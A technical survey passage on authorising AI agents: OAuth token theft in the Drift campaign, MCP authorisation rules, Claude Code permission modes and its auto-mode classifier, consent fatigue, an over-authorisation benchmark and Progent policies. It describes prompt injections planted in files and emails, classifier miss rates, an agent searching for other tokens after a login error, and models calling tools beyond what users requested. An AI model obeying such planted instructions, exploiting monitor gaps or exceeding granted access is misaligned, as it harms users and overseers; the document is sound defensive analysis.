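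Narrower scopes would have limited what the stolen tokens could reach. Larsen and colleagues don't list the scopes, but the queries show that the tokens covered at least the four kinds of record above. A sales chat agent plausibly needs to look up a customer and record a conversation. Its need for thousands of old support cases is less clear, unless the company also uses it for support. Google advised customers to check the activity of the "Drift connection user", so there was apparently also a Salesforce account whose permissions customers could have cut.

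In the same campaign, a narrower grant limited what the thieves could reach. On 9 August they used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Google, they could reach only the accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

Shorter access-token lifetimes would have given only limited protection, because the group also took refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News. A thief may be able to use a refresh token to keep getting new access tokens until somebody revokes it. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Refresh-token rotation, in which the authorisation server replaces the refresh token at every use, would have been more useful. If Drift and a thief both tried to use the same refresh token, the second attempt would fail and could raise an alarm.

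None of this would have changed how many customers were exposed, because one vendor stored tokens for all of them. GitHub App private keys concentrate risk in the same way.

### What each MCP revision changed

An agent that reaches outside data through MCP has to follow the protocol's OAuth rules. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how these rules developed after MCP's first release in November 2024.

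In March 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) gained an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1. Under the June revision, MCP servers, like the file store in the example above, check tokens that an authorisation server issues. That revision also required clients to name the server each token is for. The November revision added a way for servers to request further scopes during use.

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 mostly closes gaps. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) change list, a client must check which authorisation server a reply came from, if the reply states it, and must not reuse one server's client credentials at another. The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself with an authorisation server on first contact. The preferred replacement is a description of the client that the client's developer publishes at a web address.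 The Agentic AI Foundation says the revision introduces no fundamentally new authorisation concepts. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes the revision as still current in September.

These rules are all optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that servers reached over HTTP should follow them if they support authorisation. Servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from the environment, which is where Claude Code's GitHub integration kept the key that Microsoft's researchers extracted.

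### A token for one server

MCP clients must use resource indicators, an OAuth extension that ties a token to one destination. If the file store's MCP server is at `https://files.example.com`, the client puts that address in a `resource` field, both when it requests the user's consent and when it exchanges the authorisation code for a token. The authorisation server can then mark the token as intended for the file store's MCP server, and any other MCP server must reject it.

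This protects users who connect to a malicious server, whose operator could otherwise try the agent's token at other services that trust the same authorisation server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says the binding works only where the authorisation server supports it, though clients must send the field either way. The binding also wouldn't have stopped the Drift thieves, because they used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce.

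The MCP rules also forbid token passthrough, in which an MCP server calls another service using the token the client sent. Many servers have to call other services to do their work, and forwarding that token is the easiest way to do it. Under the rules, the server must instead act as an OAuth client and obtain a separate token from the other service's authorisation server.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons why an MCP server should not forward tokens to another service without checking them. A thief with a stolen token can use the server as a relay. The other service may log the request as coming from the wrong party. A client whose token works with both the server and the other service can also bypass the server and any limits it applies.

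Under this rule, a server that obtains its own upstream tokens usually has to store them for every user, as Drift's platform did, and that store becomes a target for theft. The guidance doesn't mention this drawback. It is still the better arrangement, because each token can have its own scope and its owner can revoke it separately. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, 81 connected to another service in this way.

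### A read that succeeds and a write that needs more

Suppose the user asks the agent to read a quarterly report in the file store and later to correct a figure in it. The first request goes like this:

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server answers with a 401 error, names the scope `files:read`, and gives the address of a document that identifies its authorisation server.
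2. The client reads the document, sends the user through the consent steps, and gets a token for this server with `files:read`.
3. The client repeats the call with the token. The server checks that the token is valid, intended for this server and sufficient for reading, then returns the report.

When the agent tries to correct the figure, the client sends the same token and the server refuses:

```
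HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:write"
```

The client can now start a step-up, a request for more scope when a call needs it. It adds `files:write` to the scopes it has already requested and sends the user back to the authorisation server. If the user approves, the client gets a new token and retries the call. If not, the report stays unchanged. The client should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as final.

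This is better than asking for every permission at the start, because a user who never asks for a change never grants write access. The second consent screen also appears when the user has some idea of what the agent is doing. If the user has only asked for a summary and the agent requests write access, something may be wrong, perhaps an instruction planted in the report.

Until it expires, however, the new token can write to every file the user can, unless the service offers a narrower scope. The identity vendor Descope lists a rule that clients combine old and new scopes among the July 2026 changes. This keeps users from losing `files:read` when they approve `files:write`, but nothing in the flow removes write access once the agent has corrected the figure. An agent that works in the same connection for months will tend to accumulate every permission it has ever needed. A client could prevent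 this by starting each task with only the baseline scopes, but users would then see more consent screens.

The servers decide how precise each request is. The MCP guidance lets a server ask for only the missing scope, but recommends adding related scopes that are often used together, to reduce interruptions. If the server names no scope in its first refusal, the client falls back to requesting every scope the server lists. The guidance considers this compatible with least privilege because general-purpose clients don't know which scopes matter and the user can decide on the consent screen. That is a generous reading of least privilege, since it leaves the hardest decision to the user, who has the least information. The fallback is safe only if servers follow the guidance's warning against listing every scope they have.

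A background agent has no user to ask for approval. Clients acting on their own behalf may attempt the step-up or abort the request immediately, and the authorisation server's configuration determines whether they get the scope.

### How MCP servers authenticate in practice

Three studies suggest that many MCP servers don't use scopes at all. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find candidates, then contacted each one to confirm that it was a live MCP server. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) collected addresses from eleven sources and tested how the servers behaved. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports the security vendor Astrix's research into the code of open-source servers, whether or not anyone was running them.

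| Study | Date | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | October 2025 | More than 5,200 open-source servers | 88% need credentials, 53% rely on long-lived static secrets, 8.5% use OAuth |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% no authentication, 30.45% OAuth, 29.00% a static token or key |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 internet-facing servers | 91.8% without OAuth |

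The samples differ too much to show a trend. Padilla's 91.8% is not directly comparable with the 69.55% without OAuth in Zhou and colleagues' sample, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. Padilla also tested only 414 of the 640 servers he had confirmed, and open servers are presumably easier to test. The population changes quickly too. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% were gone three days later.

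Servers without authentication aren't always dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of them and found mostly tests and demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

Servers that do use OAuth often implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. In 96.6% of the servers, they found a flaw in dynamic client registration. For example, some authorisation servers let anyone register a client anonymously and choose where the server would send the user's authorisation code. The 119 aren't a random sample of the 2,428 OAuth servers, because the researchers tested only those that supported dynamic client registration and that they could access. The July 2026 decision to deprecate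 this kind of registration looks right on this evidence, although authorisation servers can keep it for older clients.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many of the services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth. This is partly why static keys persist, and better MCP rules can't make those services support it.

### Scopes that are too coarse

Even a careful client can request only the scopes a service offers, and it can't always pick the narrowest one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's catalogue of 517 APIs, which lists the scopes that authorise each operation. Any one of an operation's listed scopes is enough to authorise it, and Google leaves the choice to the developer.

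MCP's rules require servers to treat a broad scope as including narrower ones. But two scopes can each permit an operation without either including the other. For example, a file store might have one scope for reading every file and another for reading and editing only the files a user has picked. Either scope would let an agent read a report the user has picked. The first exposes more data and the second allows more damage, so the better choice depends on the task.

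*Beyond OAuth* argues that finer scopes can't close the gap between scopes and tasks. If the task is to pay an invoice, the amount may come from a document on a different server, and no scope fixed in advance can refer to it. The paper proposes a separate mechanism, PAUTH, to authorise the specific operations a task implies.

The argument is sound for payments, but finer scopes are still useful. If the stolen tokens hadn't allowed access to support cases, the thief would have found fewer passwords, even if the scopes still didn't describe the task. MCP also lets a server work out the required scopes from the arguments of a call. For instance, the server could ask for write access to one folder, if the authorisation server can issue such a scope. The MCP server still couldn't check the invoice on another company's server.

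### Consent that nobody reads

Step-up relies on people reading consent screens. South's worry that users approve by reflex applies here too, and each extra prompt makes reflexive approval more likely. The MCP guidance warns that users will instead decline when a screen lists too many scopes. Both reactions are plausible, but neither source measures how often they happen.

Sometimes the user never sees the consent screen. An MCP server that connects to another service may use one fixed identity there for all its clients. After a user approves that identity once, the other service may store the approval in a browser cookie and skip the consent screen next time. If the MCP server lets anyone register a client, an attacker can register one and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the cookie lets the request through without a consent screen, and the resulting authorization code goes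 to the attacker. This is a confused deputy again, because the MCP server uses consent the user gave for one client to serve another. The rules therefore require such servers to get consent for each client separately, on a page that shows the client's name, the scopes and the address that will receive the result.

Zhou and colleagues found servers that didn't show the address. Even a complete page can mislead when the client runs on the user's computer. A malicious program on that computer can use the published description of a well-known client, and the page will then show that client's name. The specification calls for an extra warning in some of these cases, but the warning only helps people who read it.

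A user can also consent with full understanding and still expose somebody else's data. South gives the example of a chief financial officer who connects an agent to company data and has it answer questions in a chat channel. The agent could reveal salaries that the officer is allowed to see but others in the channel are not. OAuth has no standard way to limit the agent to what everyone in the channel is allowed to see.

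### Narrow connections that add up

Each authorisation server has a record only of the access it has granted. If one lets an agent read customer cases and another lets it send email, neither has a record that the agent can do both. Drawing on 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name the two main gaps in existing systems as aggregation bounds (limits on what permissions can add up to) and enforcement at the moment of the tool call.

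They suggest tracking, for every call, who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the call came from. An OAuth token records only part of the chain of authority and nothing about the content's origin. Tracking authority also becomes difficult when agents hand work to other agents, which *Overlaying Governance* says OAuth was never designed to handle efficiently.

*MCP Poses Security Risks* reports that Golan Yosef of the security vendor Pynt assessed more than 280 popular MCP servers and estimated that the risk rises from 9% with one server connected to 92% with ten. Ten independent risks of 9% would combine to about 61%, so the estimate seems to include risks that exist only when servers are used together. The increase is more believable than the exact figures, which come from a vendor and depend on what Yosef counted as risky.

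In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) asks what becomes possible when one agent's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence. An agent that can't open the payroll files may still be able to approve another agent's request to open them, and a review of the first agent's direct permissions could miss that.

Parisel's method starts by arranging an organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and their systems at depth 2. The distance between two permissions on different resources is

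*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Permissions in different departments are between 0.5 and 1 apart, while those in the same department but different systems are between 0.125 and 0.25 apart. Sensitivity can therefore double a distance but can't outweigh a step in the hierarchy. Two permissions on the same resource have distance zero.

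The method then links one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or the two can exchange messages. It keeps the link only if the largest distance between the relevant permissions reaches a threshold the organisation chooses.

Suppose one agent reads the support department's customer cases and writes summaries to a shared folder in the sales department. A second agent reads that folder and sends email from a sales account. Neither agent can send out the cases on its own, but together they can. If they exchange messages, the method compares all their permissions. Reading cases and sending sales email belong to different departments, so the distance is at least 0.5, and the method flags the pair at a threshold of 0.3.

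If the agents share only the folder, the method compares what the first can write with what the second can read. Both are the same folder, so the distance is zero and no threshold above zero flags the pair, even though the cases can leak by the same route. Parisel intends this and leaves the shared resource to ordinary access controls. The method is therefore useful for choosing which combinations to review first, but an organisation can't treat an unflagged pair as safe.

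The application that runs the agent can limit which connections the agent combines better than any authorisation server can, because it knows which services the user has connected. It can give the model only the connections the current task needs, for example by leaving the mail account disconnected while the agent reads customer cases.

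## Claude Code: approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks each tool call before running it. It works on a developer's computer, where it can read and edit files, run shell commands and fetch web pages. Written rules and built-in defaults settle many calls. The rest go either to the developer, who approves or refuses at a prompt, or to a second model that decides instead. The developer was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic switched to the second model, largely because developers were approving almost everything.

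### Allow, ask and deny rules

An allow rule lets a call run without approval, an ask rule makes Claude Code stop for confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the call. Each rule names a tool and can add a pattern for the commands, files or web domains it covers. This set would suit a small JavaScript project:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)", "WebFetch(domain:docs.example.com)"],
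    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny":  ["Read(./.env)"]
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If the developer added an allow rule for pushing to one branch, Claude Code would still require approval for that push. It would also require approval for a combined command that runs the tests and then pushes, because the push matches the ask rule.

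When no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. Manual mode refers most actions other than reading to the developer. In `auto` mode the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews them instead. The `dontAsk` mode is for scripts that run with nobody present, so it refuses anything that would need a prompt. The `bypassPermissions` mode runs nearly everything, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. With the rules above, four calls turn out like this:

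| Call | Manual | `auto` | `dontAsk` | `bypassPermissions` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `src/login.js` | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run `npm test` | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run `git push origin fix-login` | Developer decides | Developer decides | Refused | Developer decides |
| Fetch a page from an unknown address | Developer decides | Classifier decides | Refused | Runs |

The first call needs no rule because Claude may read files in the project's directory in every mode. An allow rule covers the tests. The push matches the ask rule, which still prompts the user in `bypassPermissions`. No rule covers the unknown address, since the allow rule for fetching covers only the documentation site. The classifier normally permits a plain request for a web page but should block one that would send out sensitive data. In all four modes, the deny rule would stop Claude from opening `.env`,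 a file where projects often keep passwords.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes two more modes. In `acceptEdits`, Claude can also edit files and run common file commands without asking, which suits people who review the changes afterwards. In `plan`, it explores the project and proposes changes but normally can't edit anything until the developer approves the plan.

A rule for shell commands matches the command's text, so it can miss the same program started by a differently worded command. Anthropic warns that such rules aren't a security boundary. The deny rule on `.env` covers Claude's file tools and the usual commands for displaying a file, but not a program that opens the file itself, as the project's own tests might. Only the operating system can reliably block such a program from reading the file.

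Developers also write security instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file of guidance for the model. These influence what Claude attempts but don't change what Claude Code permits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used an automatic classifier to estimate that the built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of such instructions, but human annotators' labels suggested that the true share is much lower. For example, the controls can't enforce an instruction never to commit secrets, because it concerns a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect.

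### Settings an organisation can enforce

Administrators can distribute managed settings, which override the developer's own settings, the project's settings and command-line options. Administrators can use these to switch off `bypassPermissions` or auto mode, or to make Claude Code ignore every permission rule except the organisation's. A deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other, so a developer can add restrictions but can't use an allow rule to remove the organisation's.

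Mods, which are extensions that can answer permission checks, are an exception. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. If either is present, the mod can't override the deny rule unless the organisation changes that default.

A project can include its own rules in its repository. Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules immediately, but applies the allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them. Otherwise, anyone who published a repository could grant Claude Code permissions on the computers of people who downloaded it. Allow rules can't pre-approve changes to certain protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, because an agent could edit those settings to widen its permissions.

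### Whether people read the prompts

Manual mode works only if somebody reads the prompts. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company reported that users accept 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. (They may of course reject a plan for being a poor plan rather than a dangerous one.)

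Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

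The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often. The decline over a session is probably more reliable than the 13.6%, and it fits older findings that people notice security warnings less as they see more of them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in an independent survey of 203 developers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research panel. Of the respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%.

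Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code did only slightly better than the others, at 61% against 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents did worse than those who didn't, at 70% against 43%. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The developers were describing their own habits, though people rarely exaggerate their carelessness in a survey, and the sample isn't representative.

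Smaller studies suggest why people stop reading consent prompts. Of 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

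Answering a prompt can also create standing access. If a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command, Claude Code usually saves an allow rule for later sessions in the same repository. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. The prototype in *Options, Not Clicks* applied each "Always Allow" only within a particular boundary, while the comparison version applied it to the whole tool.

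### Sandboxing instead of asking

A sandbox lets the operating system restrict which files and network addresses a command can reach. If a command can't reach anything important, there is less reason to ask the user to approve it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, reports that the feature cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

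By default, sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt, even if an ask rule covers the whole shell tool. An ask rule for a particular command, such as `git push`, still applies. The sandbox also restricts the programs that a command starts, so it can stop a test suite from accessing a file when a permission rule can't.

Anthropic notes that the built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (custom programs that run at set points in a session) still run directly on the computer. Running all of Claude Code in a container restricts those too. With either setup, an agent can still leak what it can read if it has network access, and damage the project if it can write to it. Somebody also has to configure the sandbox correctly, and a project that needs many outside services will need many exceptions.

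### What the auto mode classifier sees and blocks

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the rules first, then allows routine reads and edits inside the project. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages, CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file searches. It doesn't receive the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Text planted in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't persuade it to approve an action.

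Anthropic's original design has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. A separate program scans incoming tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context if any are suspected.

The classifier treats the working directory and the remote repositories configured at the start of the session as trusted. According to Anthropic, the actions it blocks by default include running downloaded code, sending sensitive data to outside services, deploying to production, mass deletion in cloud storage, and merging a pull request that no human has approved. It is also meant to stop an agent from searching for other tokens after a login error. An agent began such a search in one incident from Anthropic's internal log, much as the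 agent at PocketOS did.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

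The defaults can change too. The first version blocked pushes directly to the main branch. The current version allows pushes to any branch of the working repository, except those whose names suggest deployment or publication, if the content passes the other checks. A team that relied on the old default now needs an ask rule or branch protection.

Anthropic published error rates for the original classifier on three test sets:

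| Test set | Size | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases were also limited to actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

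Later tests gave better results, though Anthropic ran or commissioned them. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that it had allowed. In tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

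Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the first preview, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. *Choose a permission mode* now lists isolation as an optional extra. The improved results support relaxing the recommendation somewhat, but a sandbox is still useful because it limits the damage from actions the classifier misses.

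### A session of four hundred calls

Suppose an agent makes 400 calls in a long session, and rules and automatic approvals settle 100 of them. In Manual mode, the developer gets prompts for the other 300. Reading each one for ten seconds would take 50 minutes. At an approval rate of 97%, the developer would refuse nine. A sandbox that cut the prompts by 84% would leave 48, which would take eight minutes to read.

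In auto mode, the classifier reviews the 300 calls. If all are harmless and the 0.4% rate applies, it wrongly blocks 300 × 0.004 = 1.2 of them on average. The chance that it wrongly blocks at least one is 1 − 0.996³⁰⁰, or about 70%. That is tolerable because the agent can usually try another way. The fast filter alone would wrongly block about 25, enough that the user would be prompted for approval again.

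If three of the 300 calls are dangerous, and the decision-maker misses each one independently with probability *m*, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)³.

| Decision-maker | Miss rate | Chance that at least one of three gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment | 86.4% | Over 99% |
| Auto mode on the same commands | 11% | 30% |
| Auto mode on the 52 real actions | 17% | 43% |
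| An imagined reviewer who misses one in twenty | 5% | 14% |

Misses probably aren't independent, since a classifier that misjudges one action is likely to misjudge a similar one. Most sessions presumably contain no dangerous call. Still, a classifier with these error rates can't be the only protection for a production database. The last row also shows that a reviewer who reads the prompts carefully could outperform auto mode, though few people seem to manage that for 300 prompts.

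### How Codex and GitHub Copilot divide the decision

OpenAI's Codex combines similar controls. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes its approval modes, fixed policies and operating-system sandbox. Codex also has a Full Access mode and an Auto-review mode, which is its counterpart to Claude Code's auto mode.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in July 2026 with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded in Auto-review mode and 19.03% in Full Access mode, which runs without Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in `bypassPermissions` mode, which runs without auto mode's classifier. The difference between the companies therefore mostly reflects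 their models, and auto mode had very few attacks left to prevent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, which could change the result.

By contrast, nobody approves individual calls when GitHub Copilot runs in GitHub Agentic Workflows. The containers, read-only access and output checks described earlier determine what it can do.

### Should a person approve each consequential action?

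Few people defend an approval prompt for every command, but people disagree about prompts for the smaller number of actions that are hard to undo or affect others.

Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. It describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, because the classifier's misses tend to come from misjudging what the user agreed to, which the user knows best. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

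One argument against approving each action is that people often approve overreach when asked. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote policies in advance. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a benchmark on which automated review missed some escalations when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

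Showing fewer prompts should help, but Anthropic's experiment suggests it won't be enough. Testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before much fatigue had built up. What the prompt shows probably matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone.

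InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits on files, network access and execution over relying only on prompts or the model's behaviour. Fixed limits are the sounder base, and a few well-designed approvals can supplement them. For the JavaScript project, the ask rule on `git push` is worth keeping, ideally with a prompt that shows the commits and whether the destination is public. The main branch should still be protected on GitHub, in case the developer approves the push without looking.

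## Progent and its successors: checking each tool call against a policy

Claude Code applies mostly the same rules to every task in a project, so they have to cover whatever a developer might reasonably ask for. A policy written for one request can be much narrower. Progent, a research system developed mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, writes a policy for each request and uses ordinary software to check every tool call against it. This extra machinery is needed because telling the model to stay within its task is not enough.

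### Telling the model to use only what it needs

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such instructions work. It counts a tool call as over-authorisation if the call goes beyond what the user's words strictly require. For example, a banking agent asked to check a user's balance needs only one tool. If it also fetches the transaction history and card details, those calls are over-authorisation, even though the agent has permission to make them and nobody has attacked it.

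The benchmark covers eight areas, including banking, healthcare and smart homes, with six tools in each. Two annotators worked out the smallest sufficient set of tools for 240 requests. The researchers then reworded the requests to get 720 in all, split equally between precise, moderately specific and vague. They tested seven models: Qwen3.6-Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-v3, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code.

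Without special instructions, the models called 1.72 tools for each one needed. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest ratio, 1.18, but it also skipped a fifth of the tools it needed. DeepSeek-v4-Pro had the highest, 2.39. Zhang and colleagues then tried five instructions, with these average results:

| Instruction in the prompt | Tools called for each one needed | Needed tools that were called |
|---|---|---|
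| None | 1.72 | 93% |
| State what the user is asking for before acting | 1.74 | 96% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
| Ask one question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |
| Use only the tools on this list | 0.96 | 95% |

The list of tools worked best, but it contained exactly the tools each request required, which an operator wouldn't normally know in advance. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the models made more excess calls, roughly in proportion to the additions. The models were fairly good at keeping to a list, then, and the difficulty lies in writing the right one. (The clarifying question looks worse than it probably is, because nobody in the benchmark answered it and the agent scored zero for that request.)

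The standard is strict. For "Give me an update on my finances", it allows only the checking account balance, though many people would also want to hear about their savings. Annotators who judged 340 excess calls from the user's point of view considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted, and had no strong view on the rest. For precise requests, 93% of the excess calls were unwanted, but the models made few of them. For vague requests, the models used 2.7 tools for each one needed, so much of the problem is guessing what the user meant.

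Zhang and colleagues also had models review their own plans. The model had to justify each planned call with words from the request and drop any call it couldn't justify. On moderate and vague requests, this cut the ratio for four models from 2.28 to 1.68, but the share of needed tools they called also fell, from 94% to 89%. Asking for justifications without the removal step raised the ratio to 2.42, apparently because the models treated a written reason as permission.

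These tests involved no attacker. A prompt injection can override an instruction to use only the minimum access, and many operators have no other safeguard. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which 84–96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the surrounding software.

### A Progent rule and two payments

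*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) moves the decision about whether to allow a tool call out of the model. A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. When a call is refused, the rule's fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or, by default, return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

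Suppose a user asks an agent to pay £120 to a plumber whose account is `PLUMBER-01`. In simplified notation, the policy for the payment tool could be:

```
forbid send_money when amount > 500
       fallback: ask the user
allow  send_money when recipient == "PLUMBER-01"
                   and amount <= 120
```

The agent first proposes `send_money("PLUMBER-01", 120)`. Progent checks the forbid rules for `send_money` before the allow rules, much as Claude Code does. The amount is below £500, so the forbid rule doesn't apply. Both conditions of the allow rule hold, so Progent allows the payment.

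Suppose the agent has read an email with a planted instruction and proposes `send_money("STRANGER-07", 120)`. The forbid rule doesn't apply either, but the allow rule doesn't cover this recipient. Progent refuses any call that no rule allows, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The agent gets an error that explains the refusal and can go on with its task.

Removing the payment tool would have stopped the second payment too, but it would also have stopped the first. For any agent whose job requires risky actions, limiting a tool's arguments therefore works much better than limiting which tools it can use.

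The policy's conditions check only the arguments of the current call, so they would not stop the agent from paying the plumber £120 a second time. Rules of this kind work best for tools with clearly separated arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. For shell commands, they have the same weakness as Claude Code's rules.

### Who writes the policy

Few users would write such rules for every task, so Progent has a model write them. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has read anything from outside. An organisation can add fixed rules for all tasks, and a task's policy can't allow anything those rules forbid.

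The initial policy is often incomplete. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs to read mail and post to Slack. But one of the recent messages is from an attacker, who asks for the whole inbox to be forwarded. Both the honest request and the malicious one arrive in tool results, and a model that updates the policy may not be able to tell them apart.

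After a tool call, Progent first prompts a model to judge whether the policy may need to change, without showing the model the call's result. If so, the model is given the result and proposes a new policy. An injected instruction can influence that proposal, so Progent checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that policy *P* allows, then a change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing when

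*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

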